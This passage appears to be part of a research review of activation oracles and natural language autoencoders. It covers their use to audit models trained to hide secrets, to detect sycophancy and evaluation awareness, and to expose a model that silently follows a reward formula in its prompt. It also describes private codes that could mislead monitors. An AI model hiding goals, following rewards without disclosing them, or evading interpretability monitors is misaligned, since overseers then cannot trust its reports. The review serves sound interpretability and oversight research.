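That difference nearly disappeared when the words were the same. Jakkli and colleagues spliced the fragments from the complete puzzles into the reasoning on the incomplete ones. The figure fell to 57 per cent, and the oracle gave the same verdict as for the complete puzzle in 53 of 54 cases. It correctly named the missing information in at most one of the 54. The test assumes that activations on a few neutral words carry some trace of the model's confusion. A probe could have checked this assumption. If it is false, the oracle had nothing to find, but its frequent claims that information was missing also had no basis.

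The oracle also produced little useful text on two other tasks. When Jakkli and colleagues asked it for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written it, it kept producing "10" and "12", even for 1 + 1. They also tested it on sycophancy, using cases where Qwen changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle's area under the curve (AUC), the chance of ranking a random sycophantic case above a random ordinary one, was only about 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training examples, which probably raised its score.

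*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) disputes the sycophancy result. It found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, which hides a preference visible in the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On the paper's own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. This is a good reason not to score an oracle on its literal answers alone. But Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUCs, so the tendency to answer "No" doesn't fully explain their earlier result unless they calculated those AUCs from the literal answers.

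Results for backtracking were more mixed. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 points where a reasoning model stopped to reconsider, chosen so that the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. The oracle's explanation was correct and specific about 10 per cent of the time, and about 5 per cent after they removed cases that a language model could work out from the preceding text.

They then took some of the oracle's successes and edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake, without changing the words whose activations the oracle read. In one case, the model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity before the edit and by looking at the last digit after it. The oracle's explanation changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the digits "beyond the last digit", but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the activations. Over 15 such edits,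 the oracle updated its explanation correctly 8 times, each time repeating a keyword from the text immediately before the activations. It failed to update 5 times and changed to a wrong reason twice.

Many of the oracle's other answers were too vague to test. A judge model rated 49.4 per cent of them as generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits most mathematics problems. More specific answers could be far off. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

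*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of this work, recommends a run without activations and controls for text inversion as standard checks. Bauer and colleagues' benchmark for oracles includes a test that uses identical words from different contexts. They also trained an oracle on questions that are hard to answer from the preceding text. It scored better on this test and on most others, but they report that it still hallucinates frequently.

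Other researchers try to keep the question from shaping the reading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, with the two options in both orders, and averaging the results. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) goes further by having a model turn the activation into text before receiving any question. People can inspect that text, and a later question can't have influenced it, but it could still contain little more than the original input.

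### Steering the target and watching the oracle

Researchers can also intervene on the target and see whether the readout changes. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction to the target's activations at increasing strengths. At a coefficient of 0.5, the target produced greetings like "Ahoy, matey!" At 0.15, its writing had barely changed and a language model reading it detected nothing unusual, but the oracle's answers mentioned "contemplating the mysteries of the sea".

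This is the clearest evidence in their study that an oracle can pick up something absent from the text. The oracle also did better than a text-only model at choosing among four possible reasons for backtracking, 66 per cent to 47, but with only 15 questions, the difference was ten right answers against seven. It was also better at predicting the words on either side of an activation, a task close to its training.

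The pirate experiment does include an intervention, but it measures the oracle's response, not the target's. The researchers already knew what they had added, and they learned that the oracle responds to it in roughly the right way. This is a useful test, but an oracle can pass it and still give inaccurate readings. To find out whether "contemplating the sea" correctly describes some ordinary activation, or whether what it describes affects what the target writes, they would need to change whatever the phrase refers to and observe the effect on the target.

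This sensitivity may also explain part of the auditing success. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that training a model to hide one narrow secret may shift its activations in a constant direction, much as steering does, and so make the secret unusually easy to read. The Anthropic team had anticipated this concern, and 90 per cent of the training data for the models with secret words was ordinary conversation, which should weaken such a shift but may not remove it.

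## Can a written explanation be turned back into an intervention?

In the pirate experiment, Jakkli and colleagues started with a vector, added it to Qwen's activations and watched the oracle's words change. To test a readout, researchers have to go the other way and turn the words into a vector they can add to the target. A natural language autoencoder can do this because half of it is a model that turns text into activations.

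### How the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves from copies of the target model. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt with a placeholder, put the activation $h$ in the placeholder's position, and let it write an explanation $t$ of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It gets the explanation but not the activation, and a learned linear map turns its vector at the last token into a guess at $h$. With $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor,

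$$t \sim V(h), \qquad \hat{h} = R(t)$$

Training scales every activation to length 1 and minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(t)\|_2^2\right]$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor brings it down to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

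Starting the verbalizer and reconstructor as plain copies of the target works badly, because a verbalizer that has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word outputs nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce each list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. However, the verbalizer first learns from guesses that Opus made about another model's processing from the text alone. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

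After the warm start, the two models train together on new activations without any summaries. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output is a series of separate words, so there is no smooth path for passing the error back to it. Reinforcement learning gets around this. The verbalizer writes explanations, each one earns the reward

$$r = -\|h - R(t)\|_2^2$$

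and training makes high-scoring explanations more likely. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Nothing in the reward requires readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. (What a high FVE proves about the text is a question for the next section.)

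### From an edited explanation to a direction

Suppose the explanation of some activation mentions a rabbit. A researcher can change "rabbit" to "mouse", run both versions through the reconstructor and subtract one result from the other:

$$\Delta = R(t_{\text{edit}}) - R(t_{\text{orig}})$$

The researcher then adds this direction to the target's real activation, with a length that is some multiple $\alpha$ of the activation's own:

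$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Suppose the activation is $h = (6, 8)$, which has length 10. The reconstructor turns the original text into $(0.5, 0.8)$ and the edited text into $(0.8, 0.4)$, so $\Delta = (0.3, -0.4)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector has length 5, so it is $(3, -4)$. The new activation is $(9, 4)$.

Patching, a more direct method, replaces the real activation with the edited reconstruction, rescaled to the original length. In the example, that gives about $(8.9, 4.5)$. But patching in even the *unedited* reconstruction would move the activation from $(6, 8)$ to about $(5.3, 8.5)$. The same problem arises with dictionaries, where replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes more than the feature under test. Using the difference between the two reconstructions avoids this, because any error the reconstructor makes on both texts cancels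 out.

The rescaling creates a different problem. If an edit barely changes the reconstructor's output, $\Delta$ is tiny, but the formula still scales it to full size, which could produce a large push in a direction that is mostly noise. Small edits could easily cause this. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reports that changing a single claim in an explanation to a false alternative often leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

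It is also worth asking what $\Delta$ would be if the reconstructor were as good as it could possibly be. Many activations can lead to the same explanation, and the guess with the lowest squared error is their average. An ideal reconstructor would therefore give

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[h \mid t_{\text{edit}}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid t_{\text{orig}}]$$

This is the difference between the average activation that gets the "mouse" explanation and the average activation that gets the "rabbit" one. It also includes anything else that tends to differ between the two groups. If mice appear in nursery rhymes more often than rabbits do, the direction will partly represent nursery rhymes. And if the edited text is something the verbalizer would never write, the reconstructor has no matching activations to average over and has to extrapolate.

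Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, points out that two explanations can fit different distributions of activations that have the same mean. Editing one explanation into the other would then give a $\Delta$ of zero, even though they describe different things.

### Changing the rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planning in Haiku. The verbalizer's explanation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also included details that weren't in the prompt, such as a header reading "Foolish poetry!"

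The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and added the resulting direction only at the line break. Without steering, the second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In one steered version, the hunger was like that of "a ferocious mouse". Once the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

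Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", which ends the first line. So the edit seems to have replaced the planned word without producing a workable new plan for the poem.

Patching had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", but for that test the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The layer explanation is plausible, because *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA that was better at finding several models' secret words from early-layer activations than from those of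 layer 24, where it was trained. But the two patching tests differed in both model and layer, so we can't tell from them which made the difference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves raise a simpler objection to the rhyme test. The edited explanation contains the word "mouse" many times, so the direction may just make Opus more likely to write "mouse". If so, the effect would come from the words in the edit, and we would learn little about whether the original activation held a plan to write "rabbit".

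### Changing the reward

Their other steering test addresses this objection. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) contains a formula that rewards even numbers. Opus always gives an odd number without the formula, but with it, Opus nearly always gives an even number and never mentions the reward.

The verbalizer's explanations did mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations for one token at the end of the formula, where the model strongly encodes the reward. They averaged the directions from five explanations, added the average at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. It still always answered with a number, so the steering hadn't just broken the model.

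A direction that promoted the word "penalty" would not by itself produce an odd number. To give an odd number after the edit, Opus has to use the changed information about which numbers earn a reward. This makes the result much harder to explain away than the mouse example.

Another possible explanation is that the edit erased the information about the reward without turning it into information about a penalty. Opus would then have given the odd number that the user asked for, as it always does without the formula. Both explanations predict odd numbers, and a random vector doesn't help to separate them because it is unlikely to erase this particular information. A better test might have the user ask for any number. If Opus normally gave even and odd numbers about equally often, erasing the information about the reward should restore that split, while a believed penalty on even numbers should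 make it choose odd numbers well over half the time.

The behaviour is also fragile. The proportion of even answers changes a lot with the size of the reward in the formula and small details of the prompt, and it also depends on the sampling settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the experiment a toy setting and say it doesn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The experiment is good evidence that one edited explanation had roughly the effect its wording implied, but we shouldn't assume that most edits would.

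### A reusable direction from 35 edits

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) edited explanations to try to make reasoning models check their work less often. These models write out their working before they answer and often stop to check it, typically starting a paragraph with "Wait", but many of these checks change nothing.

Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The NLA reached an FVE of 0.63 on web and chat text, but only 0.30 on activations from the model's reasoning. Its explanations were still informative. They contained the word "Wait" 43.6 per cent of the time just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", and 1.7 per cent of the time before a paragraph with no sign of doubt.

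The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what text will come next. Vitenko replaced it with one of two fixed templates. The "continue" edit predicts a sentence like "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." The "doubt" edit predicts "Wait, let me double-check that." In a first experiment, Vitenko applied single edits at 200 places where an ordinary paragraph came next and 200 where "Wait" came next, then counted how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt.

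| How often doubt came next | No edit | Random vector, equally long | "Continue" edit | "Doubt" edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At breaks before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |
| At breaks before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |

Each edit had the intended effect where there was room for one. This design is better than a single edit with a random control, because two edits made in the same way had different effects and the difference matched their wording. But the objection about "mouse" applies here too, because the doubt edit contains "Wait" and Vitenko measured doubt by looking for words such as "Wait". The added vectors were also only a quarter of the activation's length, and Vitenko found that at greater strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

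For the main experiment, Vitenko took one correct solution to a competition problem and found 35 paragraph breaks in it that came just before a doubt. At each one, the continue edit gave a difference $\Delta_i$. Averaging these gives a single direction of length 1:

$$N = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i/\|\Delta_i\|}{\left\|\sum_i \Delta_i/\|\Delta_i\|\right\|}$$

On other problems, Vitenko then added $N$, scaled to the full length of the activation, at every paragraph break in the model's reasoning after the first 256 tokens. Neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor ran at this stage.

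On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, the model generated 45.8 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it generated 31.3 per cent fewer tokens and lost 3.05 points. On competition problems it lost 7 points, and larger Qwen models steered with a converted version of $N$ lost between 3 and 6.

Random directions of the same strength saved nothing and often made the answers longer. A stronger comparison is the direction Vitenko built without the NLA, by subtracting the average activation before "Wait" paragraphs from the average before ordinary paragraphs. On the 997 easier GSM8K problems, this difference-of-means direction saved 26.8 per cent and lost 0.30 points of accuracy, while $N$ saved 42.9 per cent and lost 0.78 points. Asking the model to be concise saved 37.0 per cent.

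That comparison used a separately tuned strength for each direction. When Vitenko used both at the same strength on 150 other problems, each removed roughly 90 per cent of doubtful paragraphs. Yet $N$ shortened the typical reasoning by 55 per cent, while the difference-of-means direction shortened it by only 27 per cent. So $N$ does something besides replacing doubt with continuation, and we can't tell what from the wording of the edit.

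This method shortens reasoning reasonably well, but Vitenko points out a large gap in the evidence that explanations describe activations, because nobody tested whether the verbalizer was needed. Someone could write one generic sentence about checking and another about continuing, run both through the reconstructor and subtract one output from the other. If the resulting direction worked as well as $N$, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn English into useful vectors, but not whether the verbalizer had read the activations correctly.

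Some of Vitenko's other measurements make this a serious possibility. Directions built from different solutions and different paragraph breaks were nearly identical, with cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.999, while directions from five paraphrases of the continue template had an average similarity of only 0.754. Changing the wording of the template therefore changed the direction more than changing the activations that the verbalizer read. Averaging over many places would tend to produce this pattern anyway, since it removes whatever is specific to each one. But we would also expect it if the reconstructor were mainly responding to the template.

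Vitenko also averaged the doubt edit over the same 35 places to get a direction that should make the model doubt more. The unsteered model wrote 27 to 29 doubtful paragraphs per answer. Steering with this direction at three strengths changed that number by between −1.1 and +1.3, which is indistinguishable from no change. Reversing $N$ added about 24 doubtful paragraphs at the lowest strength.

The choice of places may explain this result. All 35 came just before a doubt, so the activations there may already have contained most of what the edit was meant to add, whereas the single doubt edits had worked at ordinary paragraph breaks. Even so, the two templates look equally sensible, and only running the model showed that just one of them gave a direction that did what its text describes.

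### Other ways to get from words to a vector

A reader that only answers questions, like the one Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained, can supply an edit too. Since the reader is a neural network, a researcher can choose a question $q$ and a desired answer $a$, and calculate how to change the activation so that the reader becomes more likely to give that answer:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\nabla_h\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reader}}(a \mid q, h)$$

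Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reader}}$ is low when the reader gives the desired answer a high probability, and $\eta$ sets the step size. This method finds *any* change that alters the reader's answer. Neural networks are often sensitive to small, meaningless changes, so the edit may alter the reader's answer without having any relevant effect on the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also lists among the method's difficulties how well the reader's learned mapping from activations to text generalises. Researchers would still have to run the target with the edited activation and check whether its behaviour changes as the answer implies.

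A network can also learn to produce steering vectors from text. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one in *HyperSteer* that takes a plain-language instruction and the target model's internal state, and outputs a vector to add to the model's activations. After training on thousands of instructions, it outperformed the best existing methods for steering activations, even on instructions it hadn't been trained on, and did about as well as putting the instruction in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a newer, related method, FLAS, which learns how to move activations towards a concept described in text.

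Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call HyperSteer the closest precedent for their reconstructor. But the reconstructor learns to recover the activation that an explanation came from, while HyperSteer learns to produce whatever vector makes the target model follow an instruction. We could give HyperSteer the readout "the model is thinking about Texas" and get a vector that makes the target talk about Texas, and this would work just as well if Texas had played no part in the original activation.

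Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, get the vector from the target model itself. To find one for "black hole", they prompt the model to remember the concept, then add an unrelated sentence about Paris. They take the activations on that sentence, subtract what the sentence normally produces, and average the result. They use the same vector to score how strongly an activation expresses the concept, by comparing the two, and to intervene, by adding or removing the vector.

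The researchers tested the intervention with swaps much like the one from Texas to California. One prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". The researchers removed the vector for the concept a prompt required, added the vector for a different one, and checked whether the new concept's answer entered the model's ten most likely next tokens while the original answer dropped out. Over 2,400 trials on each of five models, this happened in 16 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the version of the method. With random directions, it happened in less than 2 per cent. Removing the old concept without adding the new one also almost never worked.

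These controls are impressive, and the edit needs no trained reconstructor. But the concepts in the swaps came from the researchers' annotations of each prompt, not from the method's readings of the activations. The swaps therefore show that the method can turn a phrase into an effective vector, but not that it produces the right phrase for an activation. On the same prompts, the correct concept was among the method's top ten candidates between 23 and 62 per cent of the time.

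*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) combines a reader with something like a dictionary. Its encoder must represent the activation using a small number of active concepts, and a decoder then answers questions from those concepts alone. Researchers can inspect which concepts an answer depended on and, in principle, remove one to see if the answer changes. However, that would intervene on the reader. To test the target model, they would also need to know what change to its own activation corresponds to removing the concept.

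### The reconstructor is part of the test

An NLA explanation is free text, like an oracle's answer, yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could derive a definite change to the activation from it, and that change could have failed to affect the target. The useful distinction among readings is therefore whether someone has a tested way to get from the reading back to the activation, not whether the reading is a dictionary feature or prose. A dictionary feature's decoder direction provides a way back by construction, but Tan and colleagues' steering scores showed that steering with it may have little of the effect the label suggests. For an NLA explanation, the way back is only as reliable as the reconstructor.

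The reconstructor learns from a single verbalizer's writing, which is a reason for caution about giving it text from other sources. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the interpretability site Neuronpedia, gave a reconstructor ordinary labels of dictionary features. The vectors it produced almost always matched the features' own vectors very badly. They call the experiment informal and suspect a conceptual error in their approach, perhaps because a feature's direction isn't the same kind of vector as a full activation. Still, the result is a reason not to run an oracle's answer through an NLA's reconstructor and treat the output as a test of the oracle.

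More worryingly, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market listings, where the true content of every activation was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer came to use some false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on that verbalizer's output, dependence on the false wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while dependence on true claims survived.

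Suppose such a pair had come to use "mirror" for activations that are about price. Changing "mirror" to "lamp" in an explanation might then reliably change what the target writes. A researcher who checked only for a change would conclude that the activation had been about mirrors. A specific prediction, such as that the target would now write about lamps, would fail and reveal the mistake, which is another reason to require such predictions.

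Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of codes in their own NLAs, since paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French only slightly worsened the reconstruction. This is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a paraphrase would probably preserve a false claim and its hidden use. An independent reconstructor would be a better check on an edit. If two separately trained reconstructors gave similar directions for changing "reward" to "penalty", and both directions made Opus choose odd numbers, a private code would be a much less likely explanation. Both the Anthropic experiments and Vitenko's used the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer.

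## Can rebuilding the activation from the text replace an intervention?

To test an NLA explanation by steering, a researcher has to pick a claim, write an alternative, predict what the target will do, and then run it many times. Computing the reconstruction score takes much less work, because it only requires turning the explanation back into a vector and comparing that with the real activation. In its announcement of NLAs, Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. If an accurate reconstruction also meant the explanation was true, researchers could skip the intervention.

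### Picking out an activation and describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation correctly describes what an activation does in the model. They distinguish identifying claims, which pick out the activation, from characterizing claims, which state what it does. In their example, an explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The two quoted words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the part about bad news wouldn't make the reconstruction worse, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not either.

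An intervention could distinguish between these versions. If the activation makes the model soften bad news, removing the relevant part should make the model's refusals blunter. If it encodes an estimate of the reader's social class, removing that part should make the model's replies to rich and poor readers more alike.

The score can't do this because the text $t$ affects the NLA training reward, $r = -\|h - R(t)\|_2^2$, only through the reconstruction $R(t)$. If a true text and a false one lead to the same reconstruction, they get the same reward.

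The formula also leaves out everything the target does after the layer where researchers recorded $h$. Suppose someone altered the later layers so that they ignored the activation for bad news. The explanation would get exactly the same score as before, although its claim about softening would now be false. (The verbalizer starts as a complete copy of the target, so it may know something about the later layers, but the score doesn't check that knowledge.)

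The steering experiments seem to count against this argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, the reconstruction moved far enough to change Opus's answers. Šekrst and Geld concede that characterizing words can move the reconstruction, but reply that a word affects the score only through where it moves the vector. Changing the word to "penalty" moved the reconstruction to a different region of activation space, and the researchers had to run Opus to find out what that region does.

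This is a good reply, but their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to characterizing claims is too strong. Suppose the verbalizer regularly mentions softening bad news for one group of activations, and the reconstructor has learned where that group lies. Writing "social class" instead would move the reconstruction elsewhere and lower the score. But the reconstructor learned this association from the verbalizer's habits, which began as Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. If the verbalizer had always written "estimating social class" for that group, the reconstructor would have learned that instead. A high score is therefore some evidence that an explanation uses words as the verbalizer usually does, but the usual description could be wrong.

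### Good reconstructions from implausible claims

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner tested how much the initial guesses matter by changing the ones that an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B first learns from. In one version, the guesses were entirely implausible. After full training, 99.3 per cent of that NLA's statements were still implausible. Yet Denamganaï (2026) reports in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that its FVE was 0.68, against 0.70 for an ordinary NLA.

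Reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible claims from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent in the altered NLA, but lowered it from 21 to 7.6 per cent in the ordinary one. A language model judged plausibility, and it may have been too strict, since it rejected more than nine in ten claims even from the ordinary NLA after training. But strictness wouldn't explain how the altered NLA could reconstruct activations almost as well as the ordinary one while making about a tenth as many plausible claims.

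### What happens when a claim is deleted

A score for a whole explanation could still contain useful information about its parts. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and checked them against the passage. The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

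On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim did more harm if the claim was related to the passage. One related false claim in the NLA's text was that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle close to the passage's subject. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak verifier of individual claims.

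Šekrst and Geld think this pattern supports their argument. A false claim about a Korean chronicle still helps to locate an activation from a passage about Korean records, so it should help more than a false claim about football. True claims should help most because they are usually closest to the passage. This seems right, but closeness and truth go together so often in claims about a text that the experiment can't separate their effects well. The experiment also included no characterizing claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results apply to claims about the input text, not about the model's thinking.

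Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training while the explanations became more informative on other tests. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report a worse trend for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. As training went on, explanations became more useful for predicting what the model would do, but also contained more unsupported details. The two results come from different models and measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither shows the decline in false claims we would expect if true claims helped reconstruction much more than false ones.

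Lek and colleagues slowed the growth of unsupported details by changing the reward, so that an explanation had to distinguish whole distributions of possible activations rather than predict a single one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also describes changes that reduce false claims. It reports that an NLA's performance on every auditing test improves early in training, but long training can make it worse at some of them. Researchers therefore can't assume that the version trained for longer will be more useful.

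### What happens when a claim is made false

Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The test uses a rescaled score,

$$\tilde{r}(t) = \frac{\cos(R(t), h) - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

where $c_0$ is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other texts. A score of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 is a perfect match in direction. If $t'$ is the explanation with one claim changed, Dingeto counts the claim as grounded when

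$$\tilde{r}(t) - \tilde{r}(t') > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. "Grounded" here only means that the reconstruction depends on the claim. A grounded claim can be false.

On web text, explanations from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84, but only 2.1 per cent of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10. The first model Dingeto used to write the edits often changed surrounding text as well, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times larger. A different model made clean edits 99.3 per cent of the time.

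The figure of about 2 per cent is a lower bound because the reconstruction isn't very sensitive, even to information that the activation contains. In a related control, Dingeto's method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the test of specific claims misses grounded ones at a similar rate, the real share would be about 7.5 per cent. This correction is rough, but even if the share were several times higher, most specific claims would still have no detectable effect.

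Many of the details may not be in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts from it only about 6 per cent of the time after correcting for chance, against 18 per cent for the general subject. Ignoring a detail that carries no information about the vector is not a flaw in the reconstructor. But the verbalizer still writes such details, and someone who saw the score of 0.84 might believe them.

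### Comparing a true account with a slightly false one

Denamganaï separates two tasks a monitor might face: working out which activation an explanation belongs to, and working out which of several explanations is true of one activation. NLA training rewards something close to the first task, but anyone who uses an explanation to oversee a model needs to do the second.

The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn each explanation into a vector, then compared that vector with the real activation. This test should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the comparison uses an activation that a human reader would never see.

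On the first task, the activation that best matched the explanation, out of 40, was the right one 95.0 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. In each conversation, Denamganaï also compared the explanation with eight written for other activations. The right explanation was the better match in all 320 comparisons.

For the second task, another language model changed one claim in each explanation and left nearly everything else alone. For example, one explanation described a user's question as concerning trademark compliance, and the model changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat the altered versions only 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing (95 per cent interval 47.1 to 72.8, from 35 conversations). The altered explanations still identified the right activation out of 40 in 94.9 per cent of cases.

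The following table gives the average increase in the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation. The angle was already about 22 degrees with the original explanation.

| Change to the explanation | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim changed to a false one | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| Explanation of a different activation | 23.86° |

Rewording the claims therefore did about thirty times as much damage as making one of them false. Falsity may still have some effect, though. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without ensuring that the new claim was false, the original beat the altered version between 48 and 51 per cent of the time, slightly less often than it beat the false versions.

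The reconstructor's score of 60.2 per cent is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true, but NLA explanations contain many false claims. If the changed claim was already false, both versions are false, and even a perfect judge of truth could only guess between them. Dingeto measured a false-claim rate of 74.7 per cent in randomly sampled explanations. If the claims in Denamganaï's test were false that often, a perfect judge would pick the original in only about 63 per cent of comparisons, close to the reconstructor's score.

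So the 60.2 per cent figure doesn't measure how well the reconstructor detects true claims. The angles are better evidence. Even if only a quarter of the original claims were true and the whole increase in error came from those, making a true claim false would add only about 0.24 degrees, a hundredth of the effect of using another activation's explanation. A researcher looking at the overall score would almost certainly miss a change that small.

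All of these false claims contradicted the conversation, so a person could have caught them by reading it. Denamganaï didn't test claims about what the model was planning or computing, which a person couldn't check against a transcript. The reconstructor might do better or worse on those.

### False words that help the reconstruction

In the tests so far, false claims mostly made little difference to the reconstruction. A private code is a bigger problem because its false claim improves the reconstruction. Such codes arose with artificial stories. Dingeto made each story by filling five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation is read after the object but before the activity, so it can't contain the activity or the ending.

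In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror and went on to paint. This explanation scored 0.94 for reconstruction. Changing "Mia", the only true detail among these, lowered the score by just 0.01, while changing "market" lowered it by 0.10 and "mirror" by 0.11. Changing "paint", an activity the story hadn't reached yet, lowered it most, by 0.14.

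Training might produce this if the verbalizer happens to write "mirror" for a certain kind of activation. The reconstructor then learns to produce that kind of activation when it receives "mirror", and the verbalizer is rewarded for continuing to use the word. This can happen without any incentive to deceive, because any convention works as long as both models follow it.

An independent reconstructor could not have learned this convention, which explains why swapping one in removed most of the dependence on false words but not the dependence on true claims. A reconstructor that was simply less accurate would have lost the dependence on true claims too. Dingeto repeated the test with an independent reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions and got nearly the same results, so the conventions were specific to the original pair rather than general to the template.

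It is less clear whether large NLAs have private codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for them, shuffling an explanation's bullet points, paraphrasing it or translating it did little damage, and the damage didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or compressing an explanation into two or three sentences did much more damage, which may have grown later in training. They attribute this to the information that such edits remove, which is reasonable. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some of the lost information may have been in false claims.

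Denamganaï found similar results with paraphrases. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent of the way to the one produced from another activation's explanation, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2 per cent. However, one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25 per cent of the way, and reading the text didn't reveal which ones.

A good paraphrase would leave a code like "mirror" intact, though. Dingeto's released NLA kept 89 per cent of its score under paraphrase but only 4 per cent when the content words were masked. So most of the score depends on what the words mean, but what they say could still be false.

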